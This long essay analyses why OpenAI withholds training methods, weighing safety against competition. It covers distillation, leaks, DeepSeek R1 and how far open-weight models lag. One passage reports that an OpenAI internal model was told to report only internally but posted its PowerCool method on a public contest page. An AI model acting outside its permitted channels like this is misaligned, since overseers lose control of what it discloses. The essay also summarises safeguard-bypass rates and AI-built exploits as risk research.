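OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a promise to collaborate freely with others in the field, but its founders soon agreed in private that the openness would not last. In January 2016 Elon Musk, one of the founders, forwarded an email from someone who thought open-sourcing AI could be very dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a response to Musk's lawsuit against the company.

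Sutskever argued for secrecy on safety grounds. If AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes".

In its public 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It also promised to promote the adoption of safety research across the AI community. By OpenAI's own standard, then, methods that make models safer should spread even if other methods don't.

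OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for the omissions in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, without ranking them. In interviews that week, Sutskever put competition first. Kahn (2023) reports in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* that Sutskever said the company was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. Sutskever told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to do the same.

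Sutskever also told Vincent that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly. That is a little odd, since in 2016 he already expected the openness to be temporary.

Critics also suspected a legal reason, because text collected from the web probably includes copyrighted work. When Vincent raised this, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

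OpenAI's chief scientist said the secrecy about GPT-4 was mainly commercial and that safety would become a reason in the future. He seems to have had in mind a model like GPT-6 Astra, which has hacking abilities. But OpenAI has said little about how its reasons have changed. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for the company and does not mention publishing research. OpenAI gave its clearest recent safety reason for secrecy when it explained why it protects its reasoning traces.

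### Attackers, defenders and the people in between

Publishing a method can help people who want to do harm, people who want to prevent it, and rival developers who mean no harm but may be careless. Let A be the extra harm that attackers do with the published method, R the extra harm from reckless rivals, and D the harm that defenders prevent because they have read it. Withholding the method reduces risk only if

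A + R > D

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines the size of A and D. The paper focuses on deliberate misuse, but an appendix suggests that similar reasoning applies to people who use a technology negligently.

Publishing a method helps a particular reader only if they can use it and would not have obtained it otherwise. If a reader can use it with probability u, and would have obtained it anyway with probability k, publication makes the difference with probability u × (1 − k), assuming the two are independent. The figures in this table are invented.

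| Reader | Can use the method | Would have it anyway | Publication makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone criminal | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Well-funded newcomer | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Leading rival | 100% | 90% | 10% |

Shevlane and Dafoe call the middle of this range the "Goldilocks zone", where people are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

Different kinds of knowledge help different groups. Scientific insights help highly capable groups that nearly made the discovery themselves, code helps less capable groups, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Frontier training methods mostly help those who can pay for a lot of computing. A lone criminal could do almost nothing with the full training method for GPT-6 Astra, but a government or large company a year behind OpenAI could do a lot with it. The exceptions are methods that make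 training much cheaper or that work on models anyone can download, because many more people could use them.

Defenders also have to be able to turn what they learn into protection. This is often easy in computer security, where a programmer who learns of a flaw can usually write a patch within weeks and an automatic update can install it on millions of machines. At the other extreme, the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe place many AI misuses nearer this extreme because such misuses exploit social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

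Software that detects AI-generated material helps less than it might seem, because attackers can run a freely available detector themselves and discard whatever it catches. Overall, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases.

That conclusion applies less directly to training methods than to the applications considered in 2020. Defenders who know how a developer trained a model can look for faults in the model as well as protect people from its misuse. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic AI made this point about GPT-4, telling Vincent that people need to know what data a model was trained on to predict where it will fail. He drew a comparison with a self-driving car that had no training in snow. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and noted that OpenAI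 gave some academic institutions access. Such access helps people find failures, though it may not help them find the causes.

Even when A + R is larger than D, a developer might still have good reason to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of open research, including economic growth, scientific progress and the ability to hold laboratories accountable.

### When secrecy buys time

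For frontier methods, R probably matters more than A, since few attackers could use them. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) gives the standard argument about R, which is that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data, and the race to build very advanced AI will be closer. A developer in a close race may be unable to pause for safety work without losing its lead to someone less careful.

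Secrecy gives a developer time to finish safety work only if its lead would be long enough with secrecy and too short without it. Bostrom imagines a control system that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI works. Suppose that a developer would lose half its lead by publishing its methods. A developer eight months ahead could finish the control system and still be first if it kept its methods secret, but not if it published them and its lead fell to four months. A developer four months ahead would lose its lead during the work even with perfect secrecy, and one two years ahead could publish and still finish in time.

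Chinese developers were about eight months behind in mid-2026, so secrecy might preserve enough of that lead for a six-month pause before one of them caught up. It could not give OpenAI six months over Anthropic, because OpenAI was not that far ahead.

A close race also makes it harder for developers to accept safety measures that weaken the product. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a long lead can choose the safe one. Openness also increases the number of developers near the front, any of which might go ahead without safeguards. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

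The case for withholding a method assumes that developers who are behind are less careful than the leader. If they are more careful, hiding methods from them increases the risk. OpenAI's charter allows for this case. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. That help would probably include sharing methods.

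Bostrom also gives several arguments for openness. Developers get frequent feedback about what their AI can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders could correct them, and may care more about the public good than a company's own staff do. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which was one of OpenAI's original reasons for being open. Altman still lists resisting the concentration of power as OpenAI's first principle, but the company now pursues it largely by giving people access to its products, which shares the benefits of AI while leaving OpenAI in control of how to build it.

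Research done long before AI becomes dangerous will probably have spread by then even if its developer withholds it, so publishing it early adds little risk. A developer could therefore start open and become closed later, much as Sutskever had proposed. But Bostrom points out that if a developer can reverse its openness, that openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI, and such a promise was one of the main reasons to want openness.

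Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. He generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, sees mixed effects from openness about capabilities, and worries most about openness on science and code in the final stages of the race. OpenAI's current policy matches his view fairly well on capabilities and science, but less well on safety techniques, because OpenAI publishes some and withholds others.

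### The parts of a training method

The safety argument is much stronger for some parts of a training method than for others. The table applies this argument to a frontier model. Each entry is a rough judgment, because the effect of disclosure depends on how much detail the developer gives.

| Item | What attackers and careless rivals gain | What defenders and the public gain | Reason for secrecy that fits |
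|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | A rough guide to cost and scale | Better estimates of energy use and running costs | Competition |
| Architecture | Any new idea that makes models cheaper or stronger | Knowledge of whether monitors can read the model's reasoning | Competition; safety for some new ideas |
| Data sources | A list of what to collect or buy | Clues to where the model will fail; evidence for copyright holders | Competition and legal risk; safety for hazardous material |
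| Training compute | A target for their own spending | A way to track the pace of AI progress | Competition |
| Reinforcement learning recipe | A way to build stronger models or improve existing ones | A chance to find faults in how the developer rewards a model | Competition and safety |
| Safety training | Some hints for getting around safeguards | Safer models from other developers | Competition; safety for a few details |
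| Evaluation methods | Hazardous questions, or answers to train on | The means to repeat and criticise the tests | Safety for the hazardous questions and hidden answers |

The safety case for withholding is weakest for parameter count and training compute, because a rival can't learn how to build anything from either number. Publishing either one could encourage racing by showing that a very large training run paid off, but rivals can already see that from the finished model.

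The case for secrecy is strongest for the reinforcement learning recipe, because anyone who has it can use it to make more than one model better at long and difficult tasks. Disclosure would still help defenders somewhat. If outsiders had known how much OpenAI relied on short-term feedback, for example, they might have warned it about flattery before the GPT-4o update. A developer could describe in general terms what it rewards without publishing the data, code and settings that a rival would need.

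Safety training is the hardest part to judge, because the same technique can make a model both safer and more profitable. When Kahn asked how OpenAI had reduced GPT-4's tendency to invent facts, Sutskever said, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." His colleagues gave a little more detail, crediting the model's size and larger dataset, human ratings of its answers, extra examples of accurate answers, and simulated conversations generated by GPT-4. Other developers could have used a full account to make their chatbots more reliable, which is a reason to publish it by the standard in OpenAI's charter but also gives the company a commercial reason to withhold it.

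Some reasons for secrecy also last longer than others. A method loses most of its danger and commercial value once rivals have something better, but copyright claims can last much longer. GPT-4's depth is still secret after more than three and a half years. It is hard to see what harm publishing it would do now, though it might give rivals a clue about Astra's depth.

### What gpt-oss shows about the remaining secrecy

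In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives several details of the kind the company withheld for GPT-4. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers. It uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, because each layer selects four of its 128 small subnetworks, called experts. Training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. People could have worked out the size and structure from the weights, but not the training time, which OpenAI chose to disclose.

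OpenAI was much vaguer about data and tuning. It described the data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and the tuning as similar to the reinforcement learning used for o3, one of its closed models. The model card's abstract (Agarwal et al., 2025) mentions "large-scale distillation", but the training section does not identify the teacher models or explain how they were used.

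OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that the company used its "most advanced" training techniques. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) cites Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who thought that OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components to avoid leaking intellectual property. Both claims can be true because a company can use secret techniques to train a model with a familiar architecture. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave Goldman an explanation that did not involve safety, saying that the release would "minimize the IP leak" and protect OpenAI's core business while giving developers something useful.

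Competition probably also encouraged OpenAI to release the weights. In 2023, Sutskever predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In January 2025, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing.

Someone who wants to misuse gpt-oss already has the model, which OpenAI cannot take back, and does not need to know how OpenAI made it. The secret most useful to such an attacker would be the reinforcement learning recipe, which they might use to make the model more dangerous than they could on their own.

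Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level of dangerous ability in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly better than existing open-weight models.

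So the recipe probably would not have made gpt-oss highly dangerous, even if an attacker had it. But Wallace and colleagues had fairly small training datasets, gave the model simple tools, and warn that some of the scores are noisy. They also did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could become. Still, OpenAI's own test suggests that hiding the recipe did little to prevent misuse of gpt-oss itself.

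The best argument for keeping the tuning method secret is that a method, unlike weights, also helps people build stronger models. The test of gpt-oss does not show that this risk is low, because it measured only what the method could do with one fairly small model. OpenAI could therefore reasonably publish the weights of a model it judged safe enough and still keep its tuning method secret.

The safety argument for withholding methods applies to techniques that would make other models much more capable. It does not justify hiding where the data came from, unless the data is hazardous or knowing its source would greatly improve a rival's model. Secrecy protects mainly against organisations that can afford to train or retrain large models, so the strength of the argument depends on how careless those organisations are and how soon they would find the techniques anyway.

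With gpt-oss, OpenAI also released some information that helps defenders. It named the published methods it used to teach the models to refuse dangerous requests and resist manipulation. It let people read the models' full reasoning traces and had not directly trained the traces to look acceptable, so that researchers could develop ways to monitor them. Wallace and colleagues described their worst-case test only in general terms, judging that the benefit of transparency outweighed the small help to attackers. They also reported that roughly halving some of the biology-related training data had made little difference to the model's ability, which gives other developers reason not to rely on that safeguard.

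Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could add up to a dangerous level of risk even if each adds only a little beyond what is already available. The same could happen with published methods. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask which rule they want the whole field to follow. A rule that developers hide the most powerful training recipes might slow a reckless newcomer. But if every developer also hid its safety training methods, each would have to discover the same problems and fixes for itself, and the least careful developers would probably be the last to do so.

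## How methods and abilities spread despite secrecy

Keeping a powerful training method secret slows a reckless developer only until that developer obtains the method or the abilities it produces. The developer can work out the method independently, hire someone who knows it, read about it in another company's paper, or get it through a leak. Without the method, it can still train its own model on the finished model's answers. OpenAI can guard against leaks, but it has little power over what other companies discover and publish, and it sells the answers that a developer could use for training.

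### Rediscovery, hiring and rivals' papers

AI developers start from much the same published research and run into the same problems, so they often arrive at the same solutions. Rivals also learn from a release what is possible. Once OpenAI sells a model with some new ability, a rival that was unsure whether months of work on it would lead anywhere knows that it can be done and only has to find out how. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, warns against assuming that China's progress rests solely on theft, because Chinese AI researchers are innovative. Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now leads a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and national security.

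The more rivals there are, the sooner one of them is likely to find a method. Suppose each rival would need T months on average, its chance of success is the same every month, and the rivals work independently. With n rivals, the first discovery takes T/n months on average. If one rival would need two years on average, the first of ten would find the method in an average of 2.4 months. Real rivals read the same papers and get stuck in the same places, so the first discovery would probably take longer. But if the first rival to find the method publishes it, all the others have it too.

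Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. Toner notes that an algorithmic secret is often a few sentences long, perhaps only one, and that these secrets frequently move between companies and countries in people's heads. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and OpenAI's former chief scientist started Safe Superintelligence. A contract can forbid people to take documents, but they will still remember which experiments failed, which can save a new employer months of work. California, where OpenAI is based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company also cannot keep its methods from its own staff, because, as Mahmood (2026) points out in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, a broad pool of engineers, researchers and support staff needs access to them.

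Companies that are behind often have good reasons to publish. A strong paper attracts recruits, and outsiders may improve a model whose weights they can download. The leading companies benefit too. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that by July 2026 prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

### Leaks

In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner lists this among several thefts from the industry. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of documents, many of them about Google's AI chips. A few months later, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training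 data to leading American developers.

Most thieves would value stolen weights more than any of this, because they could run the model immediately. Mahmood reports that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights, but this is weak evidence on its own.

One of OpenAI's own models, a long-running model whose internal use the company paused in 2026, leaked a training method. OpenAI's July 2026 post about the model describes an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model devised a schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model's weights. The schedule, called PowerCool, lowers the rate along a power-law curve as training goes on, and it significantly improved the result. OpenAI had told the model to report only on the company's internal messaging system,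 but the model also posted the work on the contest's public page.

OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but several contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it and together cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

OpenAI probably lost little, since nobody has shown that the schedule helps with frontier models. Still, closing the entry achieved nothing once others had read it. Companies now have AI agents do much of their research, so the agents know many of the methods and can disclose them, as employees can.

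### Distillation through the product

Distillation needs no leak. In its most common form today, a developer uses a strong model, the teacher, to produce training data for a weaker one, the student:

1. It collects a large number of questions in the areas where it wants the student to improve.
2. It puts them to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It discards the bad answers, for example by running the teacher's code to see whether it works.
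4. It trains the student on the questions and the remaining answers.

In the last step, the student's weights change so that the teacher's answers become more likely. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, training reduces

−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the student gives to each token of the answer after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. This is the ordinary calculation for training a language model, with the teacher's answers in place of text that people wrote.

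Google researchers developed an earlier form of distillation in 2015 for recognising images and speech. The student model learned from the probabilities that the teacher model gave to all the possible answers. A probability of 70% for "cat" and 25% for "lynx" gives the student more information about a picture than the word "cat" alone. Chatbot customers usually get only the text, so a student model trained on it needs more examples to learn the same amount.

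The teacher can also grade answers the student writes itself, and the student then learns from the scores by reinforcement learning. A Reuters report in The News describes distillation this way. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security, DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude for such grading, while two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, focused on coding and tool use.

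Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and academics distil commercial models for research. American companies object when competitors distil their models, which their terms of service forbid.

DeepSeek's experiments show how well distillation can work. The company took an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that DeepSeek had generated and filtered while building its R1 model. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam. A base model of the same size trained only with reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. But DeepSeek owned the model that generated the reasoning and could use its full reasoning traces. An outsider who sees only short answers or summaries gets much less information from each question.

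Distillation does not give the student's developer the teacher's weights, architecture, data or training recipe. It mostly improves the student in the areas the questions cover, and a small student may be unable to learn everything in the answers. The developer needs good methods of its own to surpass the teacher. Toner concludes that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but can't be used to steal a whole model.

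The teacher's safeguards may not transfer either. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, OpenAI has told Congress that safeguards are often lost when a rival copies a model's abilities, making misuse in fields such as biology and chemistry more likely. This is plausible, since someone who asks a model only about mathematics and software will collect very few examples of it refusing a dangerous request. The loss of safeguards is also OpenAI's best safety argument against distillation.

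Wide access therefore works against secrecy. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to send Claude over 16 million requests, 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Even that many requests are a small share of a popular chatbot's traffic. If each of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 had one conversation a week, together they would have produced 16 million conversations in less than six hours. Toner warns that many measures against distillation would also block legitimate customers. Rivals can learn more from a better public model, so a developer that keeps its release gap small for the public's sake also helps its rivals improve their own models.

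Hiding a model's reasoning traces protects some of the model's value without limiting who can use it. OpenAI has done this since its first reasoning model.

### From o1 to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile in competitive programming and did better than people with PhDs on a test of physics, biology and chemistry. OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its reasoning trace well, and showed that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the data, and ChatGPT showed users a summary instead of the reasoning trace.

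OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the reasoning traces. It wanted to be able to monitor them, it did not want users to see reasoning that it had not trained to be acceptable, and it had considered user experience and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on the reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision because he builds software on such models.

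Rivals soon followed OpenAI's o1-preview with reasoning models of their own. DeepSeek previewed one on November 20, 2024, and eight days later Alibaba released the weights of another. On January 20, 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model.

The central procedure is fairly simple. DeepSeek gave its base model, V3, mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts. A program gave each attempt a reward r, mainly for a correct answer and partly for using the right format. The training then compared every attempt with the rest of its group:

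A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training made attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an A of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. This method doesn't require human-written solutions or a second model to evaluate the reasoning.

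With this procedure alone, DeepSeek raised the model's score on the 2024 edition of the same mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's traces grew longer during training, and it began to check its own work. But the traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For the final R1, DeepSeek therefore added a few thousand readable examples at the start, a round of training on about 800,000 examples, and more reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 79.8% on the exam and the full version of o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek published the recipe and the weights but not the training data.

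DeepSeek published the formula for comparing attempts in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on R1 and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is strong evidence of rediscovery, since OpenAI had good reason to say otherwise. OpenAI's announcement may still have helped DeepSeek by confirming that the approach was worth a large investment.

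Hiding o1's method and traces delayed a published equivalent by at most about four months. Once the paper was published, other developers could use the method it described, including any who could not have found it themselves.

### OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek

OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also had help from its models. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI and Microsoft began to investigate whether DeepSeek had obtained data from OpenAI without permission. In a memo to the US House committee on competition with China on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American companies and said that the methods had become more sophisticated despite its attempts to stop them. According to Mahmood, who quotes the memo in testimony to the same committee, OpenAI had seen signs of distillation by several large Chinese developers and some university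 laboratories. Some had moved beyond collecting answers and also used OpenAI's models to filter data and to stand in for human raters.

Few outside observers doubt that Chinese companies distil American models, and Toner calls the evidence strong. They disagree about how much distillation contributed to R1. The House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to create R1. Mahmood points out that V3, the model underneath R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's answers were widespread on the web by then, so any developer that collected web pages would have picked some up. In the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said the pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately trained the base model on such data.

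Distillation explains R1's reasoning less well than it explains the rest of the model, because OpenAI was hiding o1's reasoning traces and DeepSeek's procedure does not need them. Distillation could more easily have improved the base model or the final tuning. DeepSeek may well have both rediscovered the method and trained on some of OpenAI's answers. Outsiders can't determine how much each contributed, because OpenAI's evidence comes from its own records and DeepSeek has not published its data.

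Governments have since joined the dispute. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon (2026), *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Three weeks later OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't address the complaint that competitors broke the terms under which they bought access.

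### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers can measure how quickly abilities spread without knowing which route they took. They pick a score on a test and compare two dates:

lag = date when the first open-weight model reaches the score − date when the first closed model reached it

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference was not statistically significant. By that rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126. At other times the gap closed completely. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B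 was level with the best closed model until September 2024.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day up to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher. On any given day the best closed model led by eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for this lead but no interval for the lag in months. The two studies used different procedures, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has widened.

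Hacking ability matters more for safety than an average over many subjects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at hacking at the time. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found it similar to one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's longer tests simulate attacks on whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

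Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, it matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
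| AISI, internal tests of 2025 models | July 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag varies with the subject. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly (*Open-weight models* page). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so using a single set of benchmarks to measure the gap over several years is misleading.

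All these figures measure past lags. A lag of four months means that the best open-weight model is as good as the best closed model was four months ago, but open-weight developers could take more or less time than that to match today's best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, matching a GPT-5.4 model only 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score.

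### Why the lag does not measure secrecy

Computing power affects these figures as well as secrecy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 11 times as much computing power as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored nearly the same. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, six months of progress would reduce the computing needed by a factor of only about 2.4. Distillation, better methods at Moonshot, training aimed at benchmarks, or an error in the estimate may each explain part of the remaining gap. With as many chips as OpenAI, Moonshot might have caught up sooner without learning any more of OpenAI's secrets.

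Distillation shortens the lag between closed and open-weight models. The lag is measured from a closed model's release, which understates it if the developer finished the model months earlier, as OpenAI had with GPT-4. If a developer uses a model for three months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after that, the measured lag is four months but the actual lag is seven. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too low. It also finds that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for tests they can see.

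Mahmood argues that the lag suggests copying, because Chinese models stay a few months behind so consistently that independent research is unlikely to be the reason. This argument is weak, because developers who read the same papers, hire from the same companies and buy chips somewhat later would also trail by a fairly steady interval. The lag between open and closed models has not been very steady either. It was 14 months for GPT-4 and close to zero in the summer of 2024. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI, and Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

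To find out what secrecy contributes, researchers would need to compare two lags:

time gained by secrecy = lag with secret methods − lag with published methods

To measure how much secrecy slows rivals, outsiders would need to compare the lag under secrecy with the lag if the methods had been published. They can observe only the first, because the leading companies have not published their methods. Suppose the observed lag is four months. If a rival with the full recipe would still have needed three months to prepare the data, train the model and test it, secrecy delayed it by one month. If the rival could have followed within a week, secrecy delayed it by nearly four months. If the rival lacked the chips to use the recipe at all, secrecy caused no delay. The evidence so far is consistent with all three cases.

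### What a few months can buy

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, since developers can monitor and restrict a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it.

The best example of a useful delay is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave access only to organisations that defend important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in this comparison, but AISI had also found it easy to bypass the safeguards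 of the open-weight models it tested earlier.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until programmers repair it and the repair reaches people's machines. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes for Firefox that the browser's maker had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions, for roughly $1,000 each. Until users receive a published fix, it can help an attacker more than it helps them. A head start of a few months is therefore most useful for software that updates quickly, and much less useful for hospital equipment or industrial machinery that its owners rarely update.

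A few months is also too short for most legislation. A lag of seven months, but not four, might be enough for a safety project like the six-month control system Bostrom imagined. But the leading companies are much closer to each other, so OpenAI might still feel unable to pause because of Anthropic.

Defenders also need access to the stronger model during the delay, which in this case lasted about four months. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself, the organisations that maintain critical software would have faced GLM-5.3 without any practice and without knowing about most of the 10,000 flaws.

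## How product revenue feeds the race, and how to tell safety motives from commercial ones

A lead of a few months earns OpenAI money as well as giving it time. It can charge more for a model while nobody else sells one as good, and spend the revenue on developing the next one. Concern for safety and the pursuit of profit are therefore both reasons for many of the same choices, including releasing models and keeping the training methods secret. Observers can learn about OpenAI's motives only from choices where safety and profit would lead it to act differently.

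### From users to the next model

OpenAI's users pay for subscriptions or look at advertisements, and some of their conversations become training data. Investors put in more money because users and revenue are growing. OpenAI spends that money on computing power and staff, builds a stronger model, and attracts more users.

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscriptions in early December 2026, or about one subscription for every twelve users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025 but took until July 2026, partly because of competition from Google and Anthropic (문, 2026, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*).

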